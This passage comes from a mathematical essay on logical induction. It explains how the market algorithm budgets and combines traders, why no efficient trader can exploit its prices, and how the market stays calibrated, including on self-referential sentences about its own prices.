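The second subroutine, Budgeter, imposes such a limit on any trader. Let the budget be $b$ dollars. If the trader's net worth fell to $-b$ or lower on an earlier day, in some world plausible on that day, Budgeter cancels all its further orders. Otherwise it compares two numbers for each world $\mathbb W$ that is plausible today. One is the money $M_{\mathbb W}$ that the trader has left there, which is $b$ plus its net worth from earlier days. The other is the loss $L_{\mathbb W}$ that today's order would cause there at today's prices. Budgeter then multiplies the order by

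$$\min_{\mathbb W}\ \frac{1}{\max\bigl(1,\ L_{\mathbb W}/M_{\mathbb W}\bigr)} .$$

If a trader with a \$2 budget has already lost \$1.50 in the worst plausible world and its next order would lose another 80 cents there, Budgeter shrinks the order to $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%, of its size, so that the trader loses at most its remaining 50 cents.

A budgeted trader's plausible net worth therefore never falls below $-b$. Any world that is plausible today was also plausible yesterday, when the trader still had some of its budget left in that world, and the scaling keeps today's loss within what was left. If the original trader's plausible net worth never comes close to $-b$, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged.

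The rule for cancelling orders is discontinuous, since it stops a trader whose net worth is slightly below $-b$ but not one whose net worth is slightly above. This is harmless because the rule depends only on past prices, which MarketMaker can no longer change. Today's prices affect the budgeting only through the scaling factor, which can be written with maxima, minima and safe reciprocals. The budgeted order is therefore still valid and continuous.

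The deductive process enters the algorithm here, through the list of plausible worlds. A trader may also use the deductive process to make its own decisions, if it can compute enough of the process in time.

### TradingFirm, or how to combine all traders

A fixed budget can also stop a trader who would have been right. The earlier trader in $1+1=2$ was down \$49.50 in some plausible world on the day before the proof appeared. Any budget up to \$49 would have stopped it before then, but a budget of \$50 would have been enough. Since no single budget suits all traders, the third subroutine, TradingFirm, uses every trader with every whole-dollar budget.

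TradingFirm first lists all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial $f$ with whole-number coefficients. On day $n$, it runs the program for at most $f(n)$ steps. If the program finishes in time with a valid order, TradingFirm uses that order, and otherwise it records no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and nobody has to determine in advance which programs are fast.

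Let $B_n^{k,b}$ be the day-$n$ order of the $k$-th trader on the list with a budget of $b$ dollars. TradingFirm adds these orders with rapidly shrinking weights:

$$F_n = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b} .$$

The sum has infinitely many terms, but a computer can evaluate it. The $k$-th trader may not trade before day $k$, so only $n$ traders are active on day $n$. From their formulas, TradingFirm can calculate a limit on how much any of them could have lost by then. Budgeter doesn't change a trader's orders when the budget is above this limit, so all versions of the trader with such budgets place the same order, and their weights add up to a single number.

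The weights also limit the firm's total losses. A trader with budget $b$ loses at most $b$ dollars, so all the versions together lose at most

$$\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\, b = \Bigl(\sum_k 2^{-k}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_b b\,2^{-b}\Bigr) = 1\cdot 2 = 2$$

dollars in any plausible world.

### Why no efficient trader exploits the prices

Each day, the complete algorithm runs TradingFirm to compute the combined order $F_n$ from the prices of earlier days, then runs MarketMaker, which uses that order to set the day's prices.

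Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. It is number $k$ on TradingFirm's list for some $k$. Leaving out its orders before day $k$ changes its net worth by a limited amount, so the shortened version still exploits the market. Its plausible net worth has a lower bound, so for some budget $b$ Budgeter never interferes. TradingFirm includes this version with weight $2^{-k-b}$, and the other versions can cancel at most \$2 of its contribution. Therefore

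$$\text{the firm's net worth} \ \ge\ 2^{-k-b}\times(\text{the trader's net worth}) - 2 .$$

If an efficient trader exploited the market, its plausible net worth would have no upper bound, and neither would the firm's. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's net worth below \$1 in every world, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The inequality also limits how much a trader can win. The firm's net worth is less than 1, so the budgeted version of the trader can never gain more than $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of \$5, the limit is \$98,304. The limit is finite, as the criterion requires, but it grows so fast with $k$ and $b$ that it barely constrains early prices.

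None of the three subroutines uses randomness, so anyone who runs the program with the same deductive process and the same lists of traders and rational numbers will get the same prices. The prices needn't be secret, because each order already specifies how the trader responds to them. The market relies on these responses being continuous. The kernel forecaster, who announces his forecast before the adversary moves, also relies on continuity.

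### Where the computing time goes

Garrabrant and colleagues optimised their definitions for clarity and say that the algorithm is impractical. They give no formula for its running time, which depends on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers. The algorithm is slow because MarketMaker's brute-force search has to cover all combinations of prices. With 20 sentences and prices in steps of a thousandth, there are about $10^{60}$ combinations. The number of sentences grows as new traders join, and the search generally needs finer prices too, because the permitted profit halves every day.

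In this search, finding the worst world for one combination of prices is relatively easy. MarketMaker checks all worlds, including inconsistent ones, so one could pick the less favourable truth value for each sentence separately. Budgeter checks only plausible worlds, and doing this directly means going through the possible combinations of truth values for all the sentences involved, about a million cases for 20 independent sentences.

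A cleverer search would still have to find approximate fixed points. Let $g$ be any continuous map of the cube into itself that is expressible with the permitted operations. A trader could order $g_i(p)-p_i$ shares of each sentence $\phi_i$. If the order earns at most $2^{-n}$ in every world at prices $p$, then each $g_i(p)$ is within $2^{-n/2}$ of $p_i$. In a world where every trade is profitable, each one earns at most $2^{-n}$. A purchase of $\phi_i$ earns $(g_i(p)-p_i)(1-p_i)$ there, and the first factor is at most the second because $g_i(p)\le 1$, so its square is at most $2^{-n}$. The argument for a sale is the same with $p_i$ in place of $1-p_i$. MarketMaker therefore has to solve the same kind of problem that makes calibration with many outcomes hard to compute.

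Admitting fewer traders reduces the computation needed. The construction still works if traders must write their orders in linear time, although the market's prices then have to reflect fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggested choosing a small set of fast traders for a limited subject and finding approximate prices by gradient descent, a standard method that improves a solution in small steps. They left open whether this would work in practice. They compared their algorithm with Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can carry out but that resembles many practical methods for combining predictions.

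Every logical inductor over axioms strong enough to describe computer programs has another limitation, which a faster algorithm would not remove. The price of each provable sentence tends to 1, but no program can calculate in advance how long this will take. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin $\varepsilon$ and compute a day after which the price stays above $1-\varepsilon$ if the sentence is provable. One could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side.

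1. The first search looks for a proof.
2. The second looks for a margin $\varepsilon$ and a day after the named one on which the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or lower.

If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't provable, another theorem in the paper shows that its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any sentence is provable, but no algorithm can do that for such axioms.

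## Calibration of a logical inductor, including on sentences about its own prices

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the market, with no separate condition on calibration. As in the weather game, a bet at the forecast price also tests the forecast. If the market's prices had a lasting bias that an efficient program could describe, some trader could profit from it.

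Measuring calibration requires a record of forecasts and outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues take a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, each of which the axioms either prove or refute, and assume that a program can write down $\phi_n$ in time polynomial in $n$. For example, $\phi_n$ might state that the $10^n$-th digit of $\pi$ is a 7. The forecast in round $n$ is $p_n = \mathbb P_n(\phi_n)$, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$. The outcome $x_n$ is 1 if the axioms prove $\phi_n$ and 0 if they refute it.

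The results pair the $n$-th sentence with the $n$-th day, but they also cover faster schedules. If two new sentences arrive each day, the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form a sequence with one new sentence a day, so any guarantee for one sentence a day applies to both sequences.

A weather forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but the market may have to price billions more sentences before anyone can work out whether $\phi_n$ is true. This delay weakens some of the guarantees.

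### Buy, wait and repeat

The simplest case is a sequence in which every sentence is a theorem. Suppose the price $p_n$ is 94 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait until the share is worth \$1 in every plausible world, and repeat. To keep its orders continuous, the trader buys a full share at 94 cents or less, nothing at 95 cents or more, and part of a share in between. It never has more than 95 cents at risk, and each completed purchase of a full share earns at least 6 cents, so its profits grow without limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, and the same argument works for any threshold below \$1, so $p_n$ must tend to 1.

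The trader has to be efficient, so it spends only a little time each day checking whether its last share has paid off, and it loses nothing by noticing late. The price of $\phi_n$ is therefore close to \$1 on day $n$ for all large $n$, even if the deductive process doesn't prove $\phi_n$ until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result Provability Induction.

Affine Provability Induction extends provability induction to combinations of sentences in which the number of shares may depend continuously on the day's prices. If such a combination has the same value in every world consistent with the axioms, its market price on day $n$ tends to that value. The proofs below rely heavily on this result.

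### A lasting bias is a profit

Most sequences contain both true and false sentences, so the prices can't all tend to 1 or 0. One can still ask whether they are too high or too low on average. As in the weather game, a test gives each round a weight $w_n$ between 0 and 1. The weight may depend on anything an efficient program can compute by day $n$ and, continuously, on all prices up to and including that day. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the test never runs out of rounds. The bias on the test is

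$$B_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,(p_i - x_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i},$$

which is positive if prices are too high and negative if they are too low. Like Dawid in 1982, Garrabrant and colleagues divide by the total weight instead of the number of days.

The Recurring Unbiasedness theorem shows that 0 is a limit point of $B_n$, so the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the bias converges, it must converge to 0, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it converges.

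For the proof, suppose that prices stay too low. For example, every day has weight 1 and the bias is below $-0.1$ from day 100 on. A trader who bought one share every day would profit in the end, but its unsettled purchases could keep growing, and so could its possible losses. The proof avoids this by using many traders who each buy only one share in total, in very small pieces.

The trader who starts on day 100 buys 1/2,020 of a share in each day's sentence for 2,020 days, finishing on day 2,119. By then the outcomes exceed the prices by more than $0.1 \times 2{,}119 = 211.9$ in total. At most 99 of this comes from the 99 days before the trader started, so more than 112.9 comes from the days when it was buying. The trader therefore gains more than $112.9/2{,}020$ dollars, or about 5.6 cents, on a total purchase of one share.

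In general, suppose the bias stays below $-2\varepsilon$. The trader who starts on day $k$ buys $\varepsilon/(k+1)$ of a share for each unit of weight until it has bought one share. A trader who starts later buys smaller pieces over a longer period, so the days it missed can reduce its advantage by at most half. Every such trader eventually gains at least $\varepsilon$ after investing at most \$1.

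Another lemma shows that a market with such a supply of profitable traders is exploitable. The strategy is again to buy, wait and repeat, with a trader that has a later starting day taking over once the previous trader's shares pay off. Since a logical inductor can't be exploited, the bias can't stay below any fixed negative number forever. The same argument with sales instead of purchases shows that it can't stay above any fixed positive number forever.

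We still have to show that the bias comes close to 0 instead of jumping back and forth across it. Each day changes the numerator of $B_n$ by at most 1, while the total weight in the denominator grows without limit. The bias therefore moves in ever smaller steps, so it must be close to 0 whenever it changes sign.

### Calibration with soft bins

To turn unbiasedness into calibration, we need weights that pick out the days on which the price lies in a given range. The weight isn't allowed to jump between 0 and 1 at the ends of the range, so Garrabrant and colleagues use one that changes gradually. For the range from 0.7 to 0.9, the weight is 0 up to a price of 0.7, rises linearly to 1 at $0.7+\delta$, stays there until $0.9-\delta$, and falls linearly to 0 at 0.9 and above. With $\delta = 0.01$, a price of 0.705 gets a weight of one half.

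The width $\delta$ of the slope may change from day to day, as long as an efficient program can compute it. If $\delta$ is $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, for example, the soft bin becomes almost identical to an ordinary bin, although its weight each day is still a continuous function of the price. Calibration with a changing width is a stronger requirement than passing the continuous tests in the weather game, which used one fixed function for all rounds.

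Recurring Calibration is the theorem for these weights. If the soft bin from $a$ to $b$ collects infinite total weight, then the weighted frequency of true sentences in it,

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,x_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i},$$

has a limit point between $a$ and $b$. If this frequency converges, its limit lies between $a$ and $b$.

The proof is short. The weighted average of the prices lies between $a$ and $b$, because prices outside that range have no weight. By Recurring Unbiasedness, the gap between this average and the frequency of truth comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. At those times the frequency is in the range or very close to it, and since the frequencies are bounded, they have a limit point in the range.

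Garrabrant and colleagues point out that bad prices can easily be calibrated. Suppose a market prices every sentence at 80 cents in a sequence that repeats four obvious truths followed by one obvious falsehood. Since 80% of the sentences are true, the market is calibrated. But a program can identify the obvious truths, and a test that gives weight only to those finds a bias of $-0.2$. Recurring Unbiasedness rules out such prices because it covers every efficient test, including tests whose weights depend only on the sentence and not on its price.

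### Clusters that never average out

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example showing that, in general, one can't ask for more than a limit point. They arrange sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the $k$-th cluster is equivalent to the statement that digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(k,k)$ of $\pi$ is even, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. With the usual definition, $\mathrm{Ack}(3,3)$ is 61, but $\mathrm{Ack}(4,4)$ is far too large to write out in decimal.

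If no efficient method can predict these digits, 50% is the right price for a sentence late in the sequence. Even at that price, the running record looks very poor. The table below uses invented truth values for the first five clusters and a constant price of 50%.

| Cluster | Size | Truth value | Sentences so far | Frequency of truth so far | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 | 100% | −0.50 |
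| 2 | 10 | false | 11 | 9.1% | +0.41 |
| 3 | 100 | true | 111 | 91.0% | −0.41 |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 1,111 | 99.1% | −0.49 |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 11,111 | 9.9% | +0.40 |

Each cluster is about nine times as large as all earlier clusters together, so the frequency of truth is at least 90% at the end of every true cluster and at most 10% at the end of every false one. In this example, the frequency is exactly 50% only on days 2, 20 and 2,202 of the first 11,111. If both truth values keep occurring, the frequency never converges, but it passes 50% each time the truth value changes. The bias at a price of 50 cents therefore has 0 as a limit point, as Recurring Unbiasedness requires.

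No efficient trader can profit from these swings. A trader that bought throughout cluster 4 and then stopped would have made money, but only by luck, because no one could compute the digit until the market had reached much later clusters.

A weather forecaster faced with the same pattern would do far better. He sees each outcome the next morning, so after one wet day at the start of a cluster he could forecast rain with certainty for the rest of it. The market's forecasts are poor only because it lacks this feedback.

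Unbiasedness over all days therefore doesn't determine the price, but a trader can sample the clusters more sparingly. Suppose the market charged 60 cents for late sentences. A trader could sell one share of a sentence in one cluster, wait to learn whether it is true, and then do the same in a later cluster. If about half of the sampled sentences are true, the trader gains 10 cents per share on average. Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into a theorem about patient tests, whose total weight between day $n$ and some later day $f(n)$ never exceeds a fixed bound. If the frequency of truth tends to 50% on all such tests, the price tends to 50 cents. The digits of $\pi$ plausibly meet this condition, but this is an assumption.

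Garrabrant and colleagues think that looking at conditional probabilities would do little to repair the record. Given that the first sentence of a cluster is true, the second should have a probability close to 100%, but one usually wants the unconditional probability of a particular sentence. The $n-1$ sentences before $\phi_n$ have $2^{n-1}$ possible combinations of truth values, so recovering the price of $\phi_n$ from the conditional probabilities would require adding up exponentially many terms, each with its own small error.

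### Convergence when the outcomes arrive in time

The bias does converge on days that lie far enough apart. Let $f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < \dots$ be a list of days, with $f(k) > k$, that can be computed in time polynomial in $f(k)$. Suppose that a program can compute the truth value of the sentence for day $f(k)$ in a number of steps at most proportional to $f(k+1)$, so that the answer is available before the next day on the list. Then, by the theorem Unbiasedness From Feedback, $B_n$ converges to 0 for every test that gives weight only to days on the list.

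The proof uses a single trader who starts with an imaginary \$1 and always stakes a small fraction of its current wealth.

1. On day $f(k)$, it buys $\varepsilon\, w_{f(k)}$ shares of that day's sentence for every dollar of its wealth.
2. On day $f(k+1)$, it sells these shares at the market price and updates its wealth.
3. It uses the new wealth to set its stake in the sentence for day $f(k+1)$.

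By day $f(k+1)$, an efficient program can compute the sentence's truth value, so Affine Provability Induction implies that the resale price is close to \$1 if the sentence is true and close to \$0 if it is false, even if the deductive process hasn't settled the sentence yet. The trader has in effect bought a ticket for $p$ and received the outcome $x$.

Because the trader stakes only a fraction of its wealth, it can never lose more than its initial dollar. Its gains and losses multiply instead of adding up, so it is easier to follow the logarithm of its wealth. Let $W$ be the total weight of the days on which it has bought and sold, and let $B$ be the bias on those days. Then

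$$\ln(\text{wealth}) \ \ge\ \varepsilon\, W\,(-B - 2\varepsilon) - C .$$

One $\varepsilon$ in the bracket covers small errors in the resale price. The other comes from the inequality $\ln(1+y) \ge y - y^2$ and covers the wealth lost when a loss is followed by a gain of the same percentage. The constant $C$ covers the early days, before the resale prices become reliable.

If the bias falls below $-3\varepsilon$ infinitely often, then at each of those times the logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least $\varepsilon^2 W - C$. Since $W$ grows without limit, the trader exploits the market. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a bias of $-0.4$ and a total weight $W$ of 500, $\varepsilon^2 W$ is 5, so \$1 would grow to at least about \$148 if $C$ were zero. The same argument with sales rules out a bias that is clearly positive infinitely often.

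The trader can lose most of this money after the bias disappears and still exploit the market, because exploitation only requires that its net worth have no upper bound. An occasional bias is therefore enough to contradict the criterion here, whereas the proof of Recurring Unbiasedness needed a bias that lasted forever. The trader stakes a fraction of its wealth on each bet, so it has to know the outcomes of its earlier bets before it makes the next one.

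In the clusters example, a suitable list includes one sentence from a cluster, skips ahead to a day by which a program could have computed the digit, and then repeats these steps. It has to leave out nearly all the clusters. On such a list, the average price and the frequency of truth must agree in the limit.

| Theorem | Days it covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring Unbiasedness | any efficient test with infinite total weight | the bias has 0 as a limit point |
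| Recurring Calibration | days with a price in a soft bin | the frequency of truth has a limit point in the bin |
| Unbiasedness From Feedback | days far enough apart to compute each outcome before the next | the bias converges to 0 |

### Sentences about today's price

The market is a program, and the axioms can describe programs, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices, such as "on day $n$, the price of $\phi_n$ lies between 60 and 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues show that the market eventually prices such sentences correctly on day $n$ itself. For large $n$, the price of the example sentence is close to \$1 if the price of $\phi_n$ is 70 cents, and close to 0 if the price of $\phi_n$ is 90 cents.

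This theorem, called Introspection, covers only prices that are inside or outside the range by at least some margin $\delta_n$. The margin may approach zero as $n$ grows, but it is always positive, and the theorem guarantees nothing about prices closer to the edge than that.

Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard tool for writing sentences that refer to themselves, supplies sentences whose prices end up in this gap. For any fraction $\theta$ between 0 and 1, it gives a sentence $\chi_n$ for each day such that the axioms prove

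$$\chi_n \ \leftrightarrow\ \bigl(\mathbb P_n(\chi_n) < \theta\bigr).$$

The sentence $\chi_n$ is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below $\theta$. This is Dawid's adversary written in arithmetic. The threshold is $\theta$, and the forecaster's rule is the market's program, which $\chi_n$ contains.

No deterministic price can be right about such a sentence. The price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ tends to $\theta$, by the Paradox Resistance theorem.

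### Why the price must approach the threshold

To prove this for $\theta = 0.8$, suppose first that the price is 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can place an order to buy a full share at 75 cents or less, nothing at 80 cents or more, and a linearly decreasing amount in between. The order is continuous, and it buys only when the price is below 80 cents. The sentence is true whenever that happens, so the trader gains more than 20 cents per share. The trader waits until the deductive process has confirmed the sentence and then repeats the purchase, never risking more than 80 cents at a time. Its profits grow without limit, which contradicts the criterion.

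Now suppose that the price is 85 cents or more on infinitely many days. The trader can place a sell order that grows from zero shares at 80 cents to one share at 85 cents. It sells only when the price is above 80 cents, and the sentence is then false, so the trader keeps the whole price and pays nothing out. Until the deductive process refutes the sentence, the trader risks at most 20 cents.

The following table combines the two orders.

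| Price of $\chi_n$ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.801 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought (+) or sold (−) | +1 | +1 | +0.4 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Truth of $\chi_n$ | true | true | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| Gain in dollars | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.328 | 0.85 |

The trader profits at every price except 80 cents, but it trades fewer shares as the price approaches 80 cents, so its gains shrink. The same argument works for any margin smaller than 5 cents, using a narrower slope, and for any other $\theta$, so the price must converge to $\theta$.

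Garrabrant and colleagues shorten the proof with Affine Provability Induction. They multiply the purchase order by $1-\chi_n$, the amount by which a share's value falls short of \$1. The product is 0 in every world consistent with the axioms, because either the price is at least $\theta$ and the order buys nothing, or $\chi_n$ is true. The product's market price must therefore tend to 0. But if the price of $\chi_n$ were below $\theta$ by a fixed margin infinitely often, the product's market price would be at least $1-\theta$ on those days.

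### Why the price can't rest on the threshold

A price of exactly $\theta$ every day would satisfy the theorem, and the trader in the table would earn nothing from it. But a price of exactly 80 cents isn't below 80 cents, so every $\chi_n$ would be false. A simpler trader could then sell one share whatever the price, wait for the refutation, and sell another, gaining 80 cents each time.

The price can't stay just below 80 cents, because every $\chi_n$ would then be true, and a trader who always bought would gain about 20 cents per share. It can't stay just above 80 cents either, because every $\chi_n$ would then be false, and a trader who always sold would profit. So the price must be below 80 cents on infinitely many days and at or above 80 cents on infinitely many others.

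Recurring Unbiasedness, applied with a weight of 1 on every day, implies that the average price and the frequency of truth come arbitrarily close to each other infinitely often. The average price tends to $\theta$, so the frequency of truth has $\theta$ as a limit point. With $\theta=0.8$, there are infinitely many times at which the price has been below 80 cents on about 80% of the days so far.

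The market fails the classical test that separates prices below 80 cents from the rest, as any deterministic forecaster must. Every sentence in the low bin is true, and every sentence in the high bin is false. When 80% of the sentences so far are true, the absolute calibration score for these two bins is about $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. No trader can bet on this error, because the trader's order would have to jump at 80 cents.

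Soft bins with steep edges closely approximate such a jump, and they show how close the price must stay to the threshold. Take a weight that, on day $n$, is 0 at prices of $\theta$ or more, 1 at prices of $\theta - 2^{-n}$ or less, and continuous in between. It selects only true sentences with a price below $\theta$, so the bias on this test would always be below $-(1-\theta)$ and could not approach 0. Recurring Unbiasedness rules this out for every test of infinite total weight, so this test must have finite total weight. The price is therefore $\theta - 2^{-n}$ or lower on only finitely many days. The mirror image of this test shows that the price is $\theta + 2^{-n}$ or higher on only finitely many days.

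From some day on, then, the price of $\chi_n$ is within $2^{-n}$ of $\theta$. If that day comes before day 1,000, the price on day 1,000 differs from $\theta$ by less than $10^{-301}$. The same holds for any other sequence of positive fractions that a program can write down in polynomial time, so the price approaches $\theta$ faster than any such sequence approaches zero. One cannot tell from the argument how early each bound begins to hold.

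### Before and after day $n$

The sentence $\chi_n$ also has a price on other days. Before day $n$, a share is a bet on its price on day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, the person will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Being confident that the claim is true would make it false, and being confident that it is false would make it true, so the person ends up with a probability so close to 80% that only the scanner can tell which side it is on.

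The market can reach this price before day $n$, by another of its properties, Preemptive Learning. If each $\phi_n$ has a price of at least $q$ on some day from $n$ onward, then for large $n$ its price on day $n$ is already at least $q$, up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". For example, let $\phi_n$ be $\chi_{2n}$, the paradoxical sentence for day $2n$. Its price on day $2n$ will be close to $\theta$, so its price on day $n$ is also close to $\theta$.

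After day $n$, $\chi_n$ is an ordinary mathematical claim that anyone with enough computing power can check by rerunning the market's program and comparing the price on day $n$ with $\theta$. The price of $\chi_n$ then moves to 0 or 1 and stays there.

### The days on which the frequency converges

Over all days, the frequency of truth among the paradoxical sentences is only guaranteed to have $\theta$ as a limit point. Unbiasedness From Feedback guarantees that the frequency converges to $\theta$ along a sufficiently sparse list of days. To determine whether $\chi_n$ is true, a program has to compute the market's prices for day $n$, which are fractions, and compare the price of $\chi_n$ with $\theta$. If each day on the list is at least as large as the number of steps this takes for the previous listed day, the program can determine each outcome by the next listed day. The bias on the listed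 days then converges to 0, and since the price converges to $\theta$, so does the frequency of truth on those days.

The list is extremely sparse because the pricing algorithm is slow. If computing the prices for day $n$ took only $2^n$ steps, a suitable list would begin with days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next day's number would have 19,729 digits.

In the long run, traders cannot get feedback much sooner by using past prices, even though the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ determines whether $\chi_n$ is true. An order on day $n+1$ can refer to that price but can respond to it only continuously. From some day on, the price is too close to $\theta$ for any efficiently written continuous formula to separate the two sides clearly. To find out which side the price was on, the trader's program would have to run the market itself, which takes too long.

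### An oracle that answers by tossing a coin

Reflective oracles resolve the same kind of paradox exactly, by using randomness. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a randomised program is to output 1, even when the program itself consults the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "liar" program, which queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is more than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the chance would be 0, and if it always answered no, the chance would be 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer at random with equal probability, which makes the chance exactly one half. A logical inductor does not randomise its prices, so its price only approaches the threshold,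 and each paradoxical sentence is either true or false.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses such an oracle to predict binary sequences and obtains a form of unbiasedness and calibration on every sequence. The argument resembles the one with traders. The predictor gives some weight to every hypothesis that a randomised program with access to the oracle can compute, including hypotheses that revise some of the predictor's own forecasts. On any sequence, the total advantage of such a revision over the predictor, measured in log probability of the actual outcomes, therefore stays below a bound that depends on the length of the program describing the revision. If the forecasts had a lasting bias that a program could correct, the advantage would eventually exceed this bound.

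The revisions must also be computed from approximations of the forecasts, which can be as accurate as needed, so they can't jump at an exact forecast value. A program can approximate the answers of a suitable reflective oracle ever more closely, but without a computable bound on how long this takes.

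## What replaces random bits, and what the replacement does not deliver

A coin protects Foster and Vohra's forecaster because the adversary can't see the draw. A logical inductor's adversary, the paradoxical sentence $\chi_n$, contains the market's whole program, and its truth depends on the exact price. The traders who test the prices lack information instead, since they must write their orders without being able to tell which side of the threshold $\theta$ the price will fall on.

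Garrabrant and colleagues explain how a paradoxical sentence gets its price. If $\theta$ is 80 cents, traders push the price towards 80 cents until none of them can tell whether it is above or below. The price must look 80% likely to be below 80 cents under any efficient inspection. If that chance looked higher, traders would buy, and if it looked lower, they would sell. The market computes the price by a fixed procedure, but to the traders, whether the price is below 80 cents looks like the toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

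### How random the price looks

A real coin of this kind would do slightly better, because with probability one its frequency of heads converges to 80%, both over all days and on the days picked out by any rule that doesn't look at the toss. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom if the frequency of true sentences converges to the same value on every efficient test of infinite total weight. They note that real coin tosses would almost surely have this property.

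For the paradoxical sentences, the theorems guarantee only that the frequency of truth keeps returning to about 80%, except on very sparse lists of days, where it converges. They do not rule out a price that stays just below 80 cents for a million days and then just above it for ten million, though coin flips would practically never produce such long runs.

A trader's view of the price is like a measurement with a small error. Someone who learns that the price is 0.80000, give or take 0.00002, can't infer which side of 0.8 it is on. The error may shrink every day as the trader's orders become steeper, but the price eventually approaches the threshold faster than the error shrinks. This is not quite the same as being unable to read the last digits of the price. The numbers 0.79999 and 0.80001 already differ in the first decimal place, so a trader who could read that one digit of the exact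 price would know the side.

The prices also become very long to write out. Any fraction $a/b$ other than $4/5$ differs from $4/5$ by at least $1/(5b)$. If the difference is at most $2^{-n^2}$, the denominator $b$ is therefore at least $2^{n^2}/5$, which has about $n^2$ binary digits. The same argument works with $n^3$, $n^4$ and so on. Whenever $\chi_n$ is true, its price is strictly below $4/5$, so for large $n$ the number of digits in the denominator exceeds any given polynomial in $n$, and an efficient trader wouldn't have time to copy the price.

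### Two ways to learn the side

A trader could find out which side of the threshold the price is on by making its order react to the price, or by having its program compute the price in advance. The continuity rule blocks the first method, and the limit on computing time blocks the second.

If we drop the continuity rule and keep the time limit, the order "buy one share below 80 cents, otherwise sell one" wins at every price. The time limit doesn't prevent this, because the order takes almost no time to write. The market computes the price, and the order only reacts to it.

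Suppose we keep the continuity rule but drop the time limit. A trader can then run the market's program for day $n$ before writing its own order for that day. It computes the exact price of $\chi_n$, which determines whether $\chi_n$ is true. If the sentence is true, the trader orders one share at any price, and otherwise it sells one share at any price. Each order is constant in the price and therefore continuous. The choice between the two orders still jumps as the price changes, but the trader's program makes that choice, and the rule restricts only the order. The trader gains about 20 cents on every purchase and 80 cents on every sale. If it waits for each outcome before trading again, it never has much more than 80 cents at risk, so it exploits the market.

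This strategy works against any computable market whose program the axioms can describe. So for every computable market, some computable trader can exploit it, even with continuous orders. Efficient traders cannot exploit a logical inductor because none of them runs long enough to compute its prices.

The construction depends on the market being able to run all the traders while none of them can run the market. It works with linear-time traders as well as polynomial-time ones. With an oracle that revealed which programs always produce valid orders, one could build a market that no computable trader could exploit, but no computable trader could run that market.

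Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the market's success with paradoxes to continuity, and suspect that reasoners with limited computing power could use continuity as a general method. The example of the simulating trader shows that continuity is only part of the explanation.

The kernel forecaster is not a counterexample. He passes every continuous test against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but those tests depend only on his forecast. A test that also depends on the history can select the days on which the forecaster's own rule, applied to the history, gives a number below 1/2. These are exactly the days in the low bin, though the test never uses the announced forecast. Together with the matching test for the high bin, this test defeats any deterministic forecaster who faces Dawid's adversary. The forecaster can add many history-based tests to his kernel, but he can't add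 this one, because he would need today's forecast to compute today's forecast.

The two simple traders in the proof are enough to make the price tend to $\theta$, so the limits on traders don't explain the convergence. A market that resisted only linear-time traders would still have to bring the price to $\theta$, but it might not have to bring it as close, because such traders have less time to write down very small widths.

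### The objection that only the test has changed

A critic could argue that logical induction does not escape the Oakes–Dawid impossibility. An observer who sorts the paradoxical sentences by their exact prices still sees the market fail the two-bin test. On this view, the market looks calibrated only because its designers excluded that test. A trading order based on the test would earn about 20 cents on 80% of the days and 80 cents on the other 20%, or 32 cents a day on average.

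The market's own prices reflect this failure. The sentence "$\chi_n$ is true, and its price on day $n$ is at least $\theta$" is a contradiction, so its price tends to 0. The market's conditional probability for $\chi_n$, given that its price is at least $\theta$, is therefore close to 0, although the market prices $\chi_n$ at about $\theta$ on the same day.

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a version of this in which the sentence $\phi_n$ states that its own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. We can use the market to answer two questions about $\phi_n$.

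- How likely is $\phi_n$, given that its later price will be exactly 50 cents? The market's answer is close to 0.
- How likely is $\phi_n$, given that its later price will be extremely close to 50 cents? The answer is about 50%.

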